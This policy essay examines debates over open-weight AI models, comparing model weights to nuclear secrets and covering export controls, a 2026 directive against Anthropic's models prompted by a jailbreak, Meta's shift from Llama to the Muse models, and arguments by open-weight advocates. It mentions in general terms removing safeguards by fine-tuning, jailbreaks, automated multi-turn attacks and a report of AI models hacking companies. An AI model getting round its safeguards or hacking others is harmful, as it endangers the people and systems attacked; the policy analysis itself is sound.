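# Meta and open-source advocates on why AI should not be locked down like nuclear secrets

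## Model weights and the comparison with nuclear secrets

Governments, AI companies and researchers disagree about who should have access to frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Some developers keep their models on their own computers and sell access, while others publish them for anyone to download. In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, defended publication on national-security grounds. He argued that closing American models would not keep them from China and would weaken the United States and its allies. National-security hawks, who want to restrict the spread of advanced AI mainly to keep a lead over China or to deny it to attackers, think publication gives away too much, though they differ on what to do instead. People on this issue often compare AI to nuclear weapons. The United States has kept its bomb designs secret since the 1940s, and the dispute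 is partly about whether AI calls for anything similar.

### What the file contains

A language model is a long calculation. It converts text into a list of numbers, runs them through dozens of layers of multiplication and addition, and produces a set of probabilities for the next token (a word or part of one). The model weights are the learned numbers that the calculation multiplies by. They start as random values. During training, the developer's computers run trillions of tokens through the model, compare each prediction with the actual next token, and shift the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Further training rewards helpful answers and refusals of dangerous requests. When training ends, the developer saves the weights to a file, which contains most of what the spending on training produced.

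Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, is a useful example because Meta published its size and training figures. Its 405 billion weights, at two bytes each, take up 810 gigabytes, which fits on a portable hard drive. Training took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and some 31 million hours of chip time. Generating each token takes roughly two operations per weight, or about 8 × 10¹¹, so the computation used in training could generate some 47 trillion tokens. Anyone who copies the file avoids the cost of training and pays only to run the model, which requires one or two servers with eight high-end chips each.

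Having the file of model weights is nearly the same as having the model. The holder still needs the hardware and a fairly short program that carries out the calculation in the right order. A person who steals or downloads the file gets a finished product but not the training data, the engineers or most of their methods, which leaves them with only part of the know-how for building its successor.

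Anyone who has the weights can also change the model by fine-tuning it, which means continuing its training on a small set of new examples at a tiny fraction of the original cost. Fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards, which are the training and filters meant to stop it from helping with harmful tasks. The US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration pointed out in 2024 that attackers can do this to a downloaded model and then distribute the altered version. The original developer cannot take back weights that have been downloaded.

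### Closed, open-weight and open-source

With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights, and customers send text to the developer's servers and get text back. The developer can log requests, filter them and shut accounts. OpenAI told the government that it had worked with Microsoft to disrupt state-backed hackers who were using two of its models, and that this would have been impossible if the hackers had been running the weights on their own machines. *Geopolitical Considerations*, a chapter of NTIA's 2024 report on open models, cites this comment but also notes that these hackers had used closed models, so adversaries may do so even when open ones are available.

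An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Meta usually calls its own releases "open source", but programmers use that term more strictly. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition for software, published a definition for AI in October 2024. It requires the weights, the code, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build an equivalent system, all on terms that let anyone use the result for any purpose. Llama 3.1 did not meet this definition because Meta did not provide enough information about its data, and its licence required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission. The OECD (2025) calls "open-source AI" a misleading legacy term and instead describes degrees of openness, in which releasing more parts of a model makes it easier for others to reproduce,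 modify and use.

Outsiders can also learn from a closed model without access to its weights. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. It can send many thousands of questions to a rival's service and use the answers as training examples. The new model picks up some of the original's abilities, mostly in the areas the questions covered, so the rival can lose ground even if its weights stay secure.

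### How nuclear secrecy works

American nuclear secrecy rests on the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which Congress rewrote in 1954. The Act defines Restricted Data as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of fissile material (the uranium or plutonium that sustains the chain reaction), and the use of that material to produce energy, unless the government has removed the data from the category. Ordinary state secrets become secret when an official decides to classify them, but Restricted Data is called "born secret" because it needs no such decision. A new idea for a bomb falls under the Act as soon as someone has it, and the government interprets this to include ideas from private citizens who have never seen a classified page.

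The government relied on that reading in 1979 when it sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The journalist Howard Morland had based the article on unclassified sources and interviews. A federal judge blocked publication for about six months, until a newspaper printed similar material and the government dropped the case. No higher court ever decided whether the born-secret doctrine violates the constitutional protection of speech.

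The system controls people as well as documents. Anyone who works with Restricted Data needs a security clearance, granted after a background investigation, and a reason to see the particular item. Separate rules require licences, inventories and armed guards for fissile material. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites around the world, treats 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, as roughly enough to make a bomb. These controls on material matter because secrets leak, as they did when Soviet spies got designs out of the wartime project. A person with a stolen blueprint still has to make or steal the fissile material, and making it takes an industrial plant that is hard to hide.

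A weights file straddles that division. It is information, as easy to copy as a blueprint, but it functions like the finished device when run on commercially available servers. Advanced chips are AI's closest equivalent to fissile material, and the United States controls their export separately. Advocates of open weights reject the nuclear comparison altogether. US officials have tried to restrict three things: the weights, the use of models that stay on their developers' servers, and the discoveries people make with models.

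### Weights: the export rule of January 2025

The Biden administration at first chose not to restrict open weights. In its July 2024 report, NTIA credited them with bringing less wealthy researchers into the field, reducing a few large developers' control of the market, and letting people use a model without sharing their data with a third party. It also identified a risk that "countries of concern" could use American models in military and intelligence work. Such countries would also need to spend less on hardware to get comparable models, which would undercut US chip controls. But open weights also had a diplomatic benefit, since foreign developers who can build on American open models have less reason to build on a rival's. NTIA acknowledged that nobody knew how much open models added to foreign military research overall. It advised monitoring the risks and building the capacity to act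 on them, without restricting open weights for the time being.

The first export limits on weights came six months later. Export controls require a government licence before goods, technology or access pass to foreigners, and the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, runs most of them. The Bureau's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), in force from 13 January 2025, added an entry for weights to the control list under export control classification number (ECCN) 4E091. To justify the rule, the Bureau cited government assessments that AI could make it easier for non-experts to develop weapons of mass destruction and could support powerful cyberattacks.

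The entry exempted published weights and covered closed weights only if the model was trained with 10²⁶ operations or more, over two and a half times the figure for Llama 3.1 405B. *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, by the trade lawyers at Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, describes the other rules. The entry also covered some weights produced abroad, if the developer had used advanced chips made with American technology. Companies with headquarters in the United States and certain allied countries could still send their own closed weights to most places without a licence, though not to countries under an arms embargo. Closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model were exempt even above the threshold.

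The Bureau exempted published weights because it judged that the economic and social benefits of letting developers publish them without a licence outweighed the risks, for the moment. Export law has also long excluded published information. The Bureau exempted closed models weaker than the best open one because somebody planning to misuse a model would have no incentive to steal a closed one when a stronger one was free to download. The odd result was that the control's reach depended on open developers, since more closed models would drop out of the controlled category each time one of them published a stronger model. Publishing weights took them outside the control under ECCN 4E091, whereas under the "born secret" rule of the Atomic Energy Act, a private person who publishes a bomb design may be committing a crime.

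The rule never had much effect. Two days before the compliance deadline of 15 May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the whole framework. The Bureau told its enforcement officials not to apply it and promised a replacement, as the law firm Morrison Foerster noted in an update to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. In July the White House went further in *America's AI Action Plan*. The plan left the decision to publish a model with its developer but recommended that the government create a supportive environment for open models, partly because they could become global standards and so had geostrategic value. This was still the official position in 2026, when some in Washington began to press for limits on Chinese open-weight models.

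### Access: the directive of June 2026

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are closed versions of the same underlying model from the American AI company Anthropic. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the general public with safeguards against, among other things, help with cyberattacks. It offered Mythos 5, which lacks some of those safeguards, to a more limited set of customers. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent the company a directive. As Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, it required a licence before any foreign national, in the United States or abroad, could use either model. Anthropic's own foreign employees lost access too. The company could not verify every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

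The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called this the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model. The government was treating the use of a model on an American server as an export, even though no weights had been transferred.

The order was prompted by a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests so that a model's safeguards fail. In *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that the letter gave no specifics and that, as far as it could tell, the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix the flaws. It said other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. It also argued that applying this standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases, though it had an obvious commercial interest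 in saying so. Anthropic still wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, through a process based on statute and technical fact.

On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls. In return, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*, Anthropic agreed to tell the government about any malicious use it found, to search for security problems and deal with them, and to help work out standards for later models. According to anonymous sources in the same article, the government may have issued the original order because it feared that a group linked to China might reach Mythos through the jailbreak.

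The order was blunt, and it worked within hours because Anthropic held the weights and could turn the service off. If the model had open weights, the government could stop the developer from hosting or updating it, but every existing copy would keep running.

### Findings: the NSA's request of late 2026

The third kind of restriction comes closest to the nuclear model because it restricts knowledge. In early December 2026, several news outlets reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes for the US government and helps protect the government's own, had asked AI companies to pause research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, traced the request to private talks that began in the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the agency that their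 work on mathematics relevant to breaking encryption was going much faster than they expected. The companies had not broken encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. One fear among intelligence officials was that China would steal the work.

OpenAI and Anthropic (2026) gave their own account in a joint statement on 5 December. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said these posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers. They had reported the weaknesses to the government and restricted access to the findings, and they would not publish their methods. The companies did not mention a pause, but they repeated the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument against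 one, that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

In a Reuters dispatch that The Jerusalem Post ran under the title *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, two anonymous sources said that all three companies had stopped such research at the NSA's request, Anthropic in October and Google in November. VandeHei was less sure that all of them had complied. According to Reuters, the NSA was also considering lasting rules that would require people in the AI industry to hold security clearances for sensitive cryptography work and give the agency a first look at any significant result. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that the government was right to make these decisions, and called encryption "a little bit of special case".

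Requiring private researchers to hold clearances, and letting the government claim a result as soon as it exists, would bring part of AI research close to the rules for Restricted Data. As of early December, these were only proposals. Reuters could not establish whether the NSA meant them as formal requirements or who would enforce them. It noted that the government has rarely used clearances to restrict theoretical science. In the 1990s, the government tried and failed to control the use and export of many advanced encryption programs.

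## Zuckerberg's argument against closing AI models, 2024 to 2026

Mark Zuckerberg argued against closing American AI models before the US government had tried to restrict weights, access or findings. He published his letter *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* on 23 July 2024, the day Meta released Llama 3.1 405B. Most of it concerns software developers and Meta's own business. He expected AI to follow the history of operating systems, in which large companies each built a closed version of Unix and later lost out to Linux, which anyone could modify. Near the end, he turns to national security and answers the main reason for guarding AI models like nuclear secrets, which is to keep them from rival states, though he never mentions nuclear weapons.

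### The theft argument

Zuckerberg wrote that some people want the United States to close its models so that China cannot get them. He thought this would fail because China would steal them. Slashdot's *Open Source AI Better for US as China Will Steal Tech Anyway* quoted his reasons: America's adversaries are skilled spies, "stealing models that fit on a thumb drive is relatively easy", and few technology companies have the security to make theft difficult. He concluded that if American developers published nothing, a few big companies and the country's adversaries would have the leading models, while startups, universities and small businesses would not. He added that closed development made it more likely that the United States would not lead at all.

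The claim about file size holds for Llama 3.1 405B, whose 810-gigabyte file fits on a one-terabyte thumb drive of the kind already sold in 2024. Copying it over a connection of one gigabit per second takes 1 hour and 48 minutes. Meta also released a version about half as big, which stores most weights in one byte instead of two. Muse Spark Open, which Meta released in October 2026, is larger, with 816 billion weights. They take up 1,632 gigabytes at two bytes each, or 816 gigabytes at one byte each, which would still fit on a one-terabyte drive. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), two desktop Macs with 512 gigabytes of memory each can hold the entire model, which is possible only if the weights average little more than one byte.

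Even a small file is hard to steal if thieves can't reach it. To argue that they could, Zuckerberg relied on his claim that most technology companies have poor security. He gave no evidence for this and did not say whether Meta was an exception. Even if he was right about 2024, companies can improve their security, so his premises show only that keeping models secret fails when security is poor, not that publishing them is better.

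Suppose China has a probability *p* of stealing a closed model while the model is still worth having. Publication raises that probability to 1. Considering only China's access, the United States loses (1 − *p*) times the value of keeping the model out of Chinese hands. If *p* is 0.9, the loss is a tenth of that value, and modest benefits to American startups could outweigh it. If better security lowers *p* to 0.3, the loss is seven-tenths. Zuckerberg's argument therefore depends on *p* being high and staying high whatever companies do to improve security. Publication also reaches far more people than theft. A spy agency has reasons to keep a stolen model to itself, while anyone can download published weights, including the Chinese military researchers who adapted an early Llama.

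Zuckerberg pointed to the startups and universities that would lose the benefits of open models. They could still rent closed models, but they couldn't modify them, run them privately, or keep using them after the provider raised the price or withdrew them. That is a real loss, though smaller than having no model.

Zuckerberg's alternative was to build a strong open ecosystem and have leading companies work closely with the US government and its allies. He wrote that this would give them a "sustainable first-mover advantage". Such an advantage seems hard to keep if China can download each model on the day of release. His best answer comes elsewhere in the letter, where he explains why publishing models would not hurt Meta. He argued that AI is so competitive that releasing any one model gives away little of a lead over the next best, and that a model improves when outsiders build tools and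 chips around it. For a country, the advantage would then lie in using each model first and setting the standard that others build on. The developer, and any government it works with, would see the model before release, and the people and data centres needed for its successor would stay in America. He did not estimate how long this head start would last or explain why Chinese companies would gain less from the same tools. His answer also weakens the theft argument, because stealing a model that confers so little advantage would do little damage.

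### Defenders with more computing power

Unlike China, most criminals and terrorists could not steal a well-guarded model, but they could easily download a published one. Zuckerberg responded to this problem with an argument about what he called the balance of power. He argued that if everyone has models of a similar generation, large institutions can use their greater computing power to check small attackers.

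The number of chips determines how many copies of a model someone can run and how long each can work. A criminal with one server might use a few copies to look for flaws in a bank's software, while the bank or its government could use thousands to find and fix the same flaws. Zuckerberg gave the example of Meta's social networks, where the company's larger AI systems catch threats from people using smaller ones.

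The argument works best where defence and attack require the same kind of work. Software comes fairly close, although defenders also have to install their fixes everywhere, and an attacker needs only one system they missed. The argument works poorly for biological weapons, because a government with a thousand times more chips than a terrorist group still has to manufacture a vaccine, test it and distribute it.

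Zuckerberg also proposed judging a model's harm by whether it helps an attacker more than a quick web search would. The technology writer M.G. Siegler took this to mean that AI should be viewed no differently from Google search on safety. That view was at least arguable in 2024, but Meta's own tests made it much harder to defend two years later.

### Why publishing suited Meta

Zuckerberg openly said that releasing Llama served Meta's interests. Apple's rules had long limited what Meta could build for the iPhone, and he did not want to depend on a competitor's closed AI model in the same way. Llama could become an industry standard only if other companies used it. Meta had already saved billions of dollars by publishing its data-centre designs, because suppliers standardised on them. Meta also did not sell access to its models, so he wrote that "releasing Llama doesn't undercut our revenue,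 sustainability, or ability to invest in research" (quoted in Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'*). He thought closed developers lobbied governments against open source partly because they did sell access.

According to an August 2026 article in Fortune, Llama gave Meta influence over the wider AI industry, while rivals earned more by selling access. The reasons in the letter also depended on Meta having no model sales to protect and no large lead to give away.

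### From Llama to a closed model

Zuckerberg predicted in the letter that Llama models would become the most advanced in the industry from 2025, but they did not. Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 and soon faced accusations that it had trained the model on test questions, which an executive denied (Fortune, July 2026). Meta then set up a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and dropped the Llama name. Chinese companies took the lead in open-weight models. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, estimated that more than 20 Chinese open-weight models were better than the best Western one until two American releases that October.

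By July 2025, Zuckerberg was writing more cautiously about open source. In a post on "personal superintelligence", meaning AI beyond human ability that works for individual people, he said that such systems would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source". As Nolan points out, he had expressed similar caution in 2024, when he told a podcast that a significant change in what AI could do might make it unsafe to publish models.

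On 8 April 2026 the new division announced its first model, Muse Spark, but did not release its weights. The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* puts it in the top five on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, just behind models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) contrasts it with Llama, which had met a "middling reaction", and reports Zuckerberg's promise that the Muse family would include new open models.

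Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April, explains why the company considered the model fit to release. Before safeguards, Meta rated it "high risk" for chemical and biological weapons. The model scored substantially above human experts on tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting, and Meta could not rule out that it would contribute substantially to an attack. With safeguards, Meta lowered the rating to "moderate or lower" and approved the model for its own assistant, Meta AI. The deployed system refused 98% of the requests in one biology test. Muse Spark was weaker against automated attackers that adapted over several messages, which got it to break Meta's content rules 44.6% of the time in a broader test.

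That approval does not apply to open weights. Meta's testers assumed that users would not have the weights, so they did not try malicious fine-tuning. Several safeguards, such as detecting repeated misuse and watching for suspicious patterns over time, also require Meta to run the model itself. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the policy behind the report, lists a move from closed to open release among the changes that call for a prompt update to the risk assessment.

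Meta's relations with Washington were also strained. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that invited developers to give the government their most capable models for up to 30 days before giving them to trusted partners. By late June every other major American developer had agreed to some form of government review, and officials were pressing Meta by email to join, according to a New York Times report summarised in *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026).

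In July Meta began selling access to its models, so one of the reasons Zuckerberg had given in 2024 for being able to publish them was no longer true. Muse Spark 1.1 was the first model that outside developers could use through Meta's paid Model API. Zuckerberg said other companies' prices had "very high margins", and *Meta Sparks A Price War*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains that Meta can undercut them because advertising can subsidise its models.

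### The essay of August 2026

Zuckerberg set out his position again on 10 August in a 6,500-word essay, *The Future is for Everyone*. He dropped the theft argument and did not mention espionage or stolen weights. He now relies mostly on the balance-of-power argument, which in 2024 he had applied mainly to small attackers, and extends it to companies, governments and AI systems themselves.

Zuckerberg argues that if only one person had a superintelligent hacker, that person could break into almost anything. If everyone had one, he argues, defenders would use theirs to find and fix flaws, and systems would end up more secure than they are today. He expects police and armed forces to stay ahead of criminals because they will have more computing power and sometimes better models. He thinks the most dangerous course is for leading developers to keep the powerful models they train for themselves,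 because nothing could then check those models.

This is an argument for wide access, not for open weights. A company could give billions of people a free assistant but keep the weights, which would give it considerable power over them. Zuckerberg's answer is partly a private mode in which not even Meta could see a user's information. Separately, he supports open-source models, but commits Meta only to releasing "some" of them.

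Zuckerberg is also less confident about biology than about software. He notes that terrorists have rarely used the chemical and biological methods already available to them, and suggests that Meta and others should change course if harmful examples appear. A developer can change a model that it alone runs, but once it has published the weights, it can change only its next release.

On China, Zuckerberg calls export controls on chips successful and wants to keep them. But he opposes restricting foreign open-weight models because he thinks this would leave Americans with worse AI and concentrate it in fewer hands. Similarly, he expects controls on physical materials to work better against biological weapons than controls on knowledge. His position resembles controlling fissile material without keeping nuclear weapon designs secret.

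He also defends distillation on the principle "that you can learn from anything you can observe", and argues that America cannot lead in open models if it restricts the practice. Chan and Ortutay (2026) report in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that Anthropic had accused the Chinese developer DeepSeek of distilling its models, and that the Trump administration had promised to crack down on Chinese companies that did so.

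Zuckerberg proposes that developers give the government early access by sharing intermediate training checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved before its training ends. Developers would also lend engineers to help find and fix weaknesses in critical systems. This would give officials a head start without a fixed waiting period before release, which he opposes because even a month's delay could end America's lead. The proposal is a more concrete version of the first-mover advantage in his 2024 argument. He does not discuss how the government would guard the checkpoints, although he had once thought that model weights were easy to steal.

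Zuckerberg also writes that "even a two-month advantage is incredibly valuable", though in 2024 he played down what a company gives up by publishing a model. If two months matter that much, a developer with a leading model has a strong reason to withhold its weights for at least that long.

### The October releases

Meta released Muse Glimmer on the day the essay appeared. With 30 billion weights, the model is small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, and it has a standard open-source licence, Apache 2.0. Its larger models followed in October. On the 12th Meta introduced Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, which Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) calls "our most capable models" and which customers can use only through Meta's services. Three days later it published the weights of Muse Spark Open. As the title of PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) indicates, this model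 is Muse Spark 1.2, with extra safety training. Meta had already released version 1.3 as a closed model.

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, said the company generally does not open-source its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that he also expected developers in China to use Muse Spark Open and considered this a good thing. If Zuckerberg's 2024 premises still hold, Muse Wonder is in the position he warned about, because China might steal its weights while American startups cannot get them.

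Meta said that Muse Spark Open met its own thresholds for release. It published detailed results with the model but was still promising a full evaluation report "soon". Lambert places the model well ahead of any other American open-weight model and behind the best Chinese ones, Kimi K3 (released in July) and GLM-5.3 (August).

Lambert is more critical of the licence. Companies that earn more than $20 million a month across their whole business need a separate agreement with Meta before they can offer products built on the model. Llama 3.1's limit of 700 million monthly users had affected only a handful of very large companies. Products must display the words "Built with Muse", and users must accept Meta's rules on using the model. The terms also cover the model's outputs, so Lambert thinks it is legally unclear whether developers can safely train other models on those outputs. This is hard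 to reconcile with Zuckerberg's defence of distillation two months earlier. Llama 3.1's licence had explicitly allowed such training, provided that the new model carried the Llama name. Lambert expects many developers to ignore the terms and Meta to pursue only the worst violations.

### The charge of self-interest

Matt Lane of the digital-rights group Fight for the Future told Chan and Ortutay that Zuckerberg was right about the importance of open-source AI. But he argued that if everyone used systems designed by Meta, only Meta would benefit, even if those systems were fully open. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety non-profit, objected to the whole project. He noted that AI models, including one of Meta's, had recently hacked other companies, and asked why Meta thought anyone could control something far more capable.

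Meta's record fits the charge of self-interest fairly well. The company published its best models while it was behind and had no model sales to protect. Once it had a competitive model to sell, it kept its best model closed and released an older version. The record also fits Meta's explanation that more capable models carry more risk, because the models most valuable to Meta are also the most likely to be dangerous. Meta's motives don't affect whether weights are easy to steal or whether defenders gain more than attackers from open models.

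Zuckerberg replied in 2024 that Meta's interests and the public's coincided. In Heath's interview *Zuckerberg on his pro-AI manifesto* (2026), he said he wanted to challenge the view in Silicon Valley that powerful models are too dangerous to distribute, though he also saw his essay as partly a recruiting pitch. He wrote in it that no one, including him, should be the sole decision-maker on superintelligence, and promised that Meta's independent directors would approve the safety criteria for new models and check each release against them. Heath considers this a meaningful check, but Zuckerberg's special voting shares still let him effectively decide who sits on the board.

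## How open-weight advocates answer secrecy, licences and bans

In March 2024, two Silicon Valley investors argued on X about comparing AI to nuclear weapons, which Zuckerberg did not mention in his letter later that year. Vinod Khosla, whose firm had invested $50 million in OpenAI, defended the company. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, accused him of lobbying to ban open source. Khosla replied, "Would you open source the Manhattan Project?" He thought AI mattered even more for national security than the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, because the United States was in a "tech economic war" with China.

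### The quarrel over the nuclear comparison

Andreessen called the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons absurd, writing that "AI isn't nukes, it's math," as Confino (2024) recounts in *Elon Musk, Marc Andreessen, and other tech billionaires bicker*. But he first took the comparison at face value, arguing that if AI in 2024 was like atomic technology in 1943, OpenAI should have had vetted staff, internal surveillance and armed guards. Instead, he thought its security was full of holes, and he assumed that China was downloading American labs' research and code every night.

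The slogan is weak because a bomb design is also largely physics and mathematics, yet the Atomic Energy Act restricts it. Andreessen's point about guards is better. Anyone who thinks models are like bombs should want to secure the laboratories first, because a ban on publication achieves little against a country whose spies already have the files. Khosla partly agreed, and said the government should provide and require protection for the most advanced AI.

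Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, had made a fuller case the previous July in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He was responding to a white paper that proposed safety standards for frontier models and discussed licensing their developers. Howard argued that a model is a general-purpose tool, like a computer or a pen, so nobody can guarantee that it will never do harm. A regulator who insisted on a guarantee would have to keep most people away from the model and let them use only a restricted service. The few who kept full access would then have a large advantage. Others would want the same power and could steal a model or train their own, which Howard thought would cost about $100 million. He expected licensing to leave the strongest models with the rich and the unscrupulous.

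Howard also objected to the word "proliferation", which the white paper had borrowed from discussions of nuclear weapons. People who copy software usually call it installing or sharing. He wanted governments to regulate what people do with models and to secure the places where harm would occur, such as chemical laboratories and machines that print DNA.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor discuss the nuclear comparison in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They use "nonproliferation" for any policy that limits how many actors can obtain powerful AI, including licences and bans on open weights. In a 2026 follow-up for the institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they explain that inspections, treaties and decades of diplomacy worked tolerably well for bombs because every bomb programme needs fissile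 material, which is hard to get. They see no such physical bottleneck for AI. The main techniques are widely known, and a capable rival can match the best models within months. To keep powerful AI from spreading, a government would have to restrict open weights, then paid access, and perhaps the movement of researchers. They also call the policy brittle, because one leak or one cheaper training method could defeat it when nobody had prepared other defences. They favour resilience, meaning the capacity to withstand attacks and recover from them.

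These writers argue that AI differs from the bomb because it has general uses, other people can reproduce it independently, and most of its users are civilians with harmless purposes. Civilian usefulness is a good argument for wide access, but nuclear technology has civilian uses too, and governments allow power stations under inspection. Closed AI services also give civilians access. AI's general uses are an argument against a licence that requires developers to prove a model is harmless, but not against one that requires them to test for a few specific dangers.

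Independent reproduction is the most important and most disputed difference. The advanced chips needed for training are something of a physical bottleneck. Kapoor and Narayanan accept export controls on chips as a modest measure, but think they do little to keep dangerous abilities from spreading when open-weight models are only months behind. But that lag is short partly because developers release models openly. If the leading open developers stopped publishing, a terrorist group could not train a replacement, and even a medium-sized country might struggle. The argument that others can reproduce the technology is therefore much stronger for China than for small attackers. Kapoor and Narayanan also concede in their 2025 essay that open releases could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, if one ever existed.

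### Kimi K3 and the proposed ban

In the first years after ChatGPT appeared, American politicians proposed several rules that would have limited open models. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wanted broad licensing, and a California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to monitor and control what others did with their models. None of these became law. In *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI* (April 2026), Ramaswamy and Perault of Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies, were confident that the politics had shifted in favour of open models. They noted that nobody in Congress was calling for a ban. But they worried about dependence on China, and said 80% of developers building with open-source tools used Chinese ones.

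In June the government cut off foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A week later Nathan Lambert and the technology writer Kevin Xu published an op-ed, *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*, on Lambert's site Interconnects, after many media outlets had turned it down. They argued that open models were the only counterweight to Anthropic and OpenAI, and that American startups used Chinese ones every day because they could not afford the alternatives. A ban, they said, would hurt those startups and push other countries towards China's models. They wanted the government to support American open models instead. They wrote only briefly about safety, saying that the security of open models near the frontier was "worth monitoring" but that transparency mostly made models safer.

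On 16 July the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, and it released the weights on 27 July. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, writes that independent measures put the model within one generation of the American frontier. Within days, officials were again discussing restrictions that the Trump administration had considered and dropped in 2025. According to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI*, these had included:

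- putting several Chinese AI companies on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist;
- an official warning about Chinese AI companies, to discourage American businesses from using their technology;
- an executive order allowing American companies to host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches;
- Commerce Department rules against Chinese open-weight models, based on its powers over supply chains, which reached the stage of a draft.

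Officials who favoured light regulation had blocked all four, but some of those officials had since left. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed developers of wanting the government to eliminate their open competitors.

The officials' second argument was about distillation. Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions. Moonshot denied the accusation. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban Chinese AI Models* quotes Lambert's view that, given the dates, Fable 5 "likely had no impact as a distillation teacher". Officials also considered declaring a national emergency to restrict commercial transactions involving Chinese models.

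The restrictions did not go ahead. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* summarises New York Times reporting that senior officials had debated sanctions, a blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers. After an industry outcry, the administration turned to making American models more competitive, at least for now.

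In August the White House completed a framework for reviewing new models before release. According to Axios's *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, developers can voluntarily submit closed models to the government, and the framework places no restrictions on open models after release. The question of Chinese models remained separate and unresolved. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told Axios that the administration seemed to fear a closed AI oligopoly more than Chinese competition. The framework was a clear win for open-weight advocates, but it is odd that it leaves open models out of pre-release testing, which matters more for them because nobody can recall their weights once they are released.

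### The letter of 24 July

The outcry included an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which Nvidia and 24 other organisations signed on 24 July. Willison (2026) counted 235 signatories by 2 August and says in *Open letters about AI development* that Microsoft organised the letter. Microsoft's later copy lists OpenAI, Google and Amazon as signatories, but not Anthropic.

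The signatories' first argument is economic. Startups, universities and hospitals can build on an open-weight model without paying to train one, and can save expensive frontier models for the problems that need them. Competition among model developers, cloud companies and chip companies then lowers prices. Ramaswamy and Perault cite an estimate that switching from closed to open models in 2025 would have cut average prices by more than 70% and saved consumers $25 billion. The signatories also want customers to control their own data and models, to avoid the kind of dependence on a single provider that Anthropic's customers experienced in June.

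On safety, the letter says that outsiders can examine open models, find weaknesses and develop safeguards, as programmers do with open-source software. The comparison is only partly right. Researchers can experiment on open weights in ways that a closed service does not allow, but they cannot read billions of numbers line by line as they would read code. And while a Linux update protects everyone who installs it, releasing a safer version of a model does not stop an attacker from using the old copy.

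The signatories also warn that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. Narayanan and Kapoor point to the 2000s, when worms spread quickly because so many computers ran Microsoft Windows. More developers would reduce this risk, but open weights do not guarantee variety. If thousands of products are built on one popular open model, they may all share its flaws, and their owners may take longer to replace it than a single provider would.

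The letter's signatories concede that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They still oppose a ban, and ask for protections against demonstrated harms. That standard is hard to apply to a catastrophe, because the demonstration might be the catastrophe itself, and by then the weights would be widely distributed.

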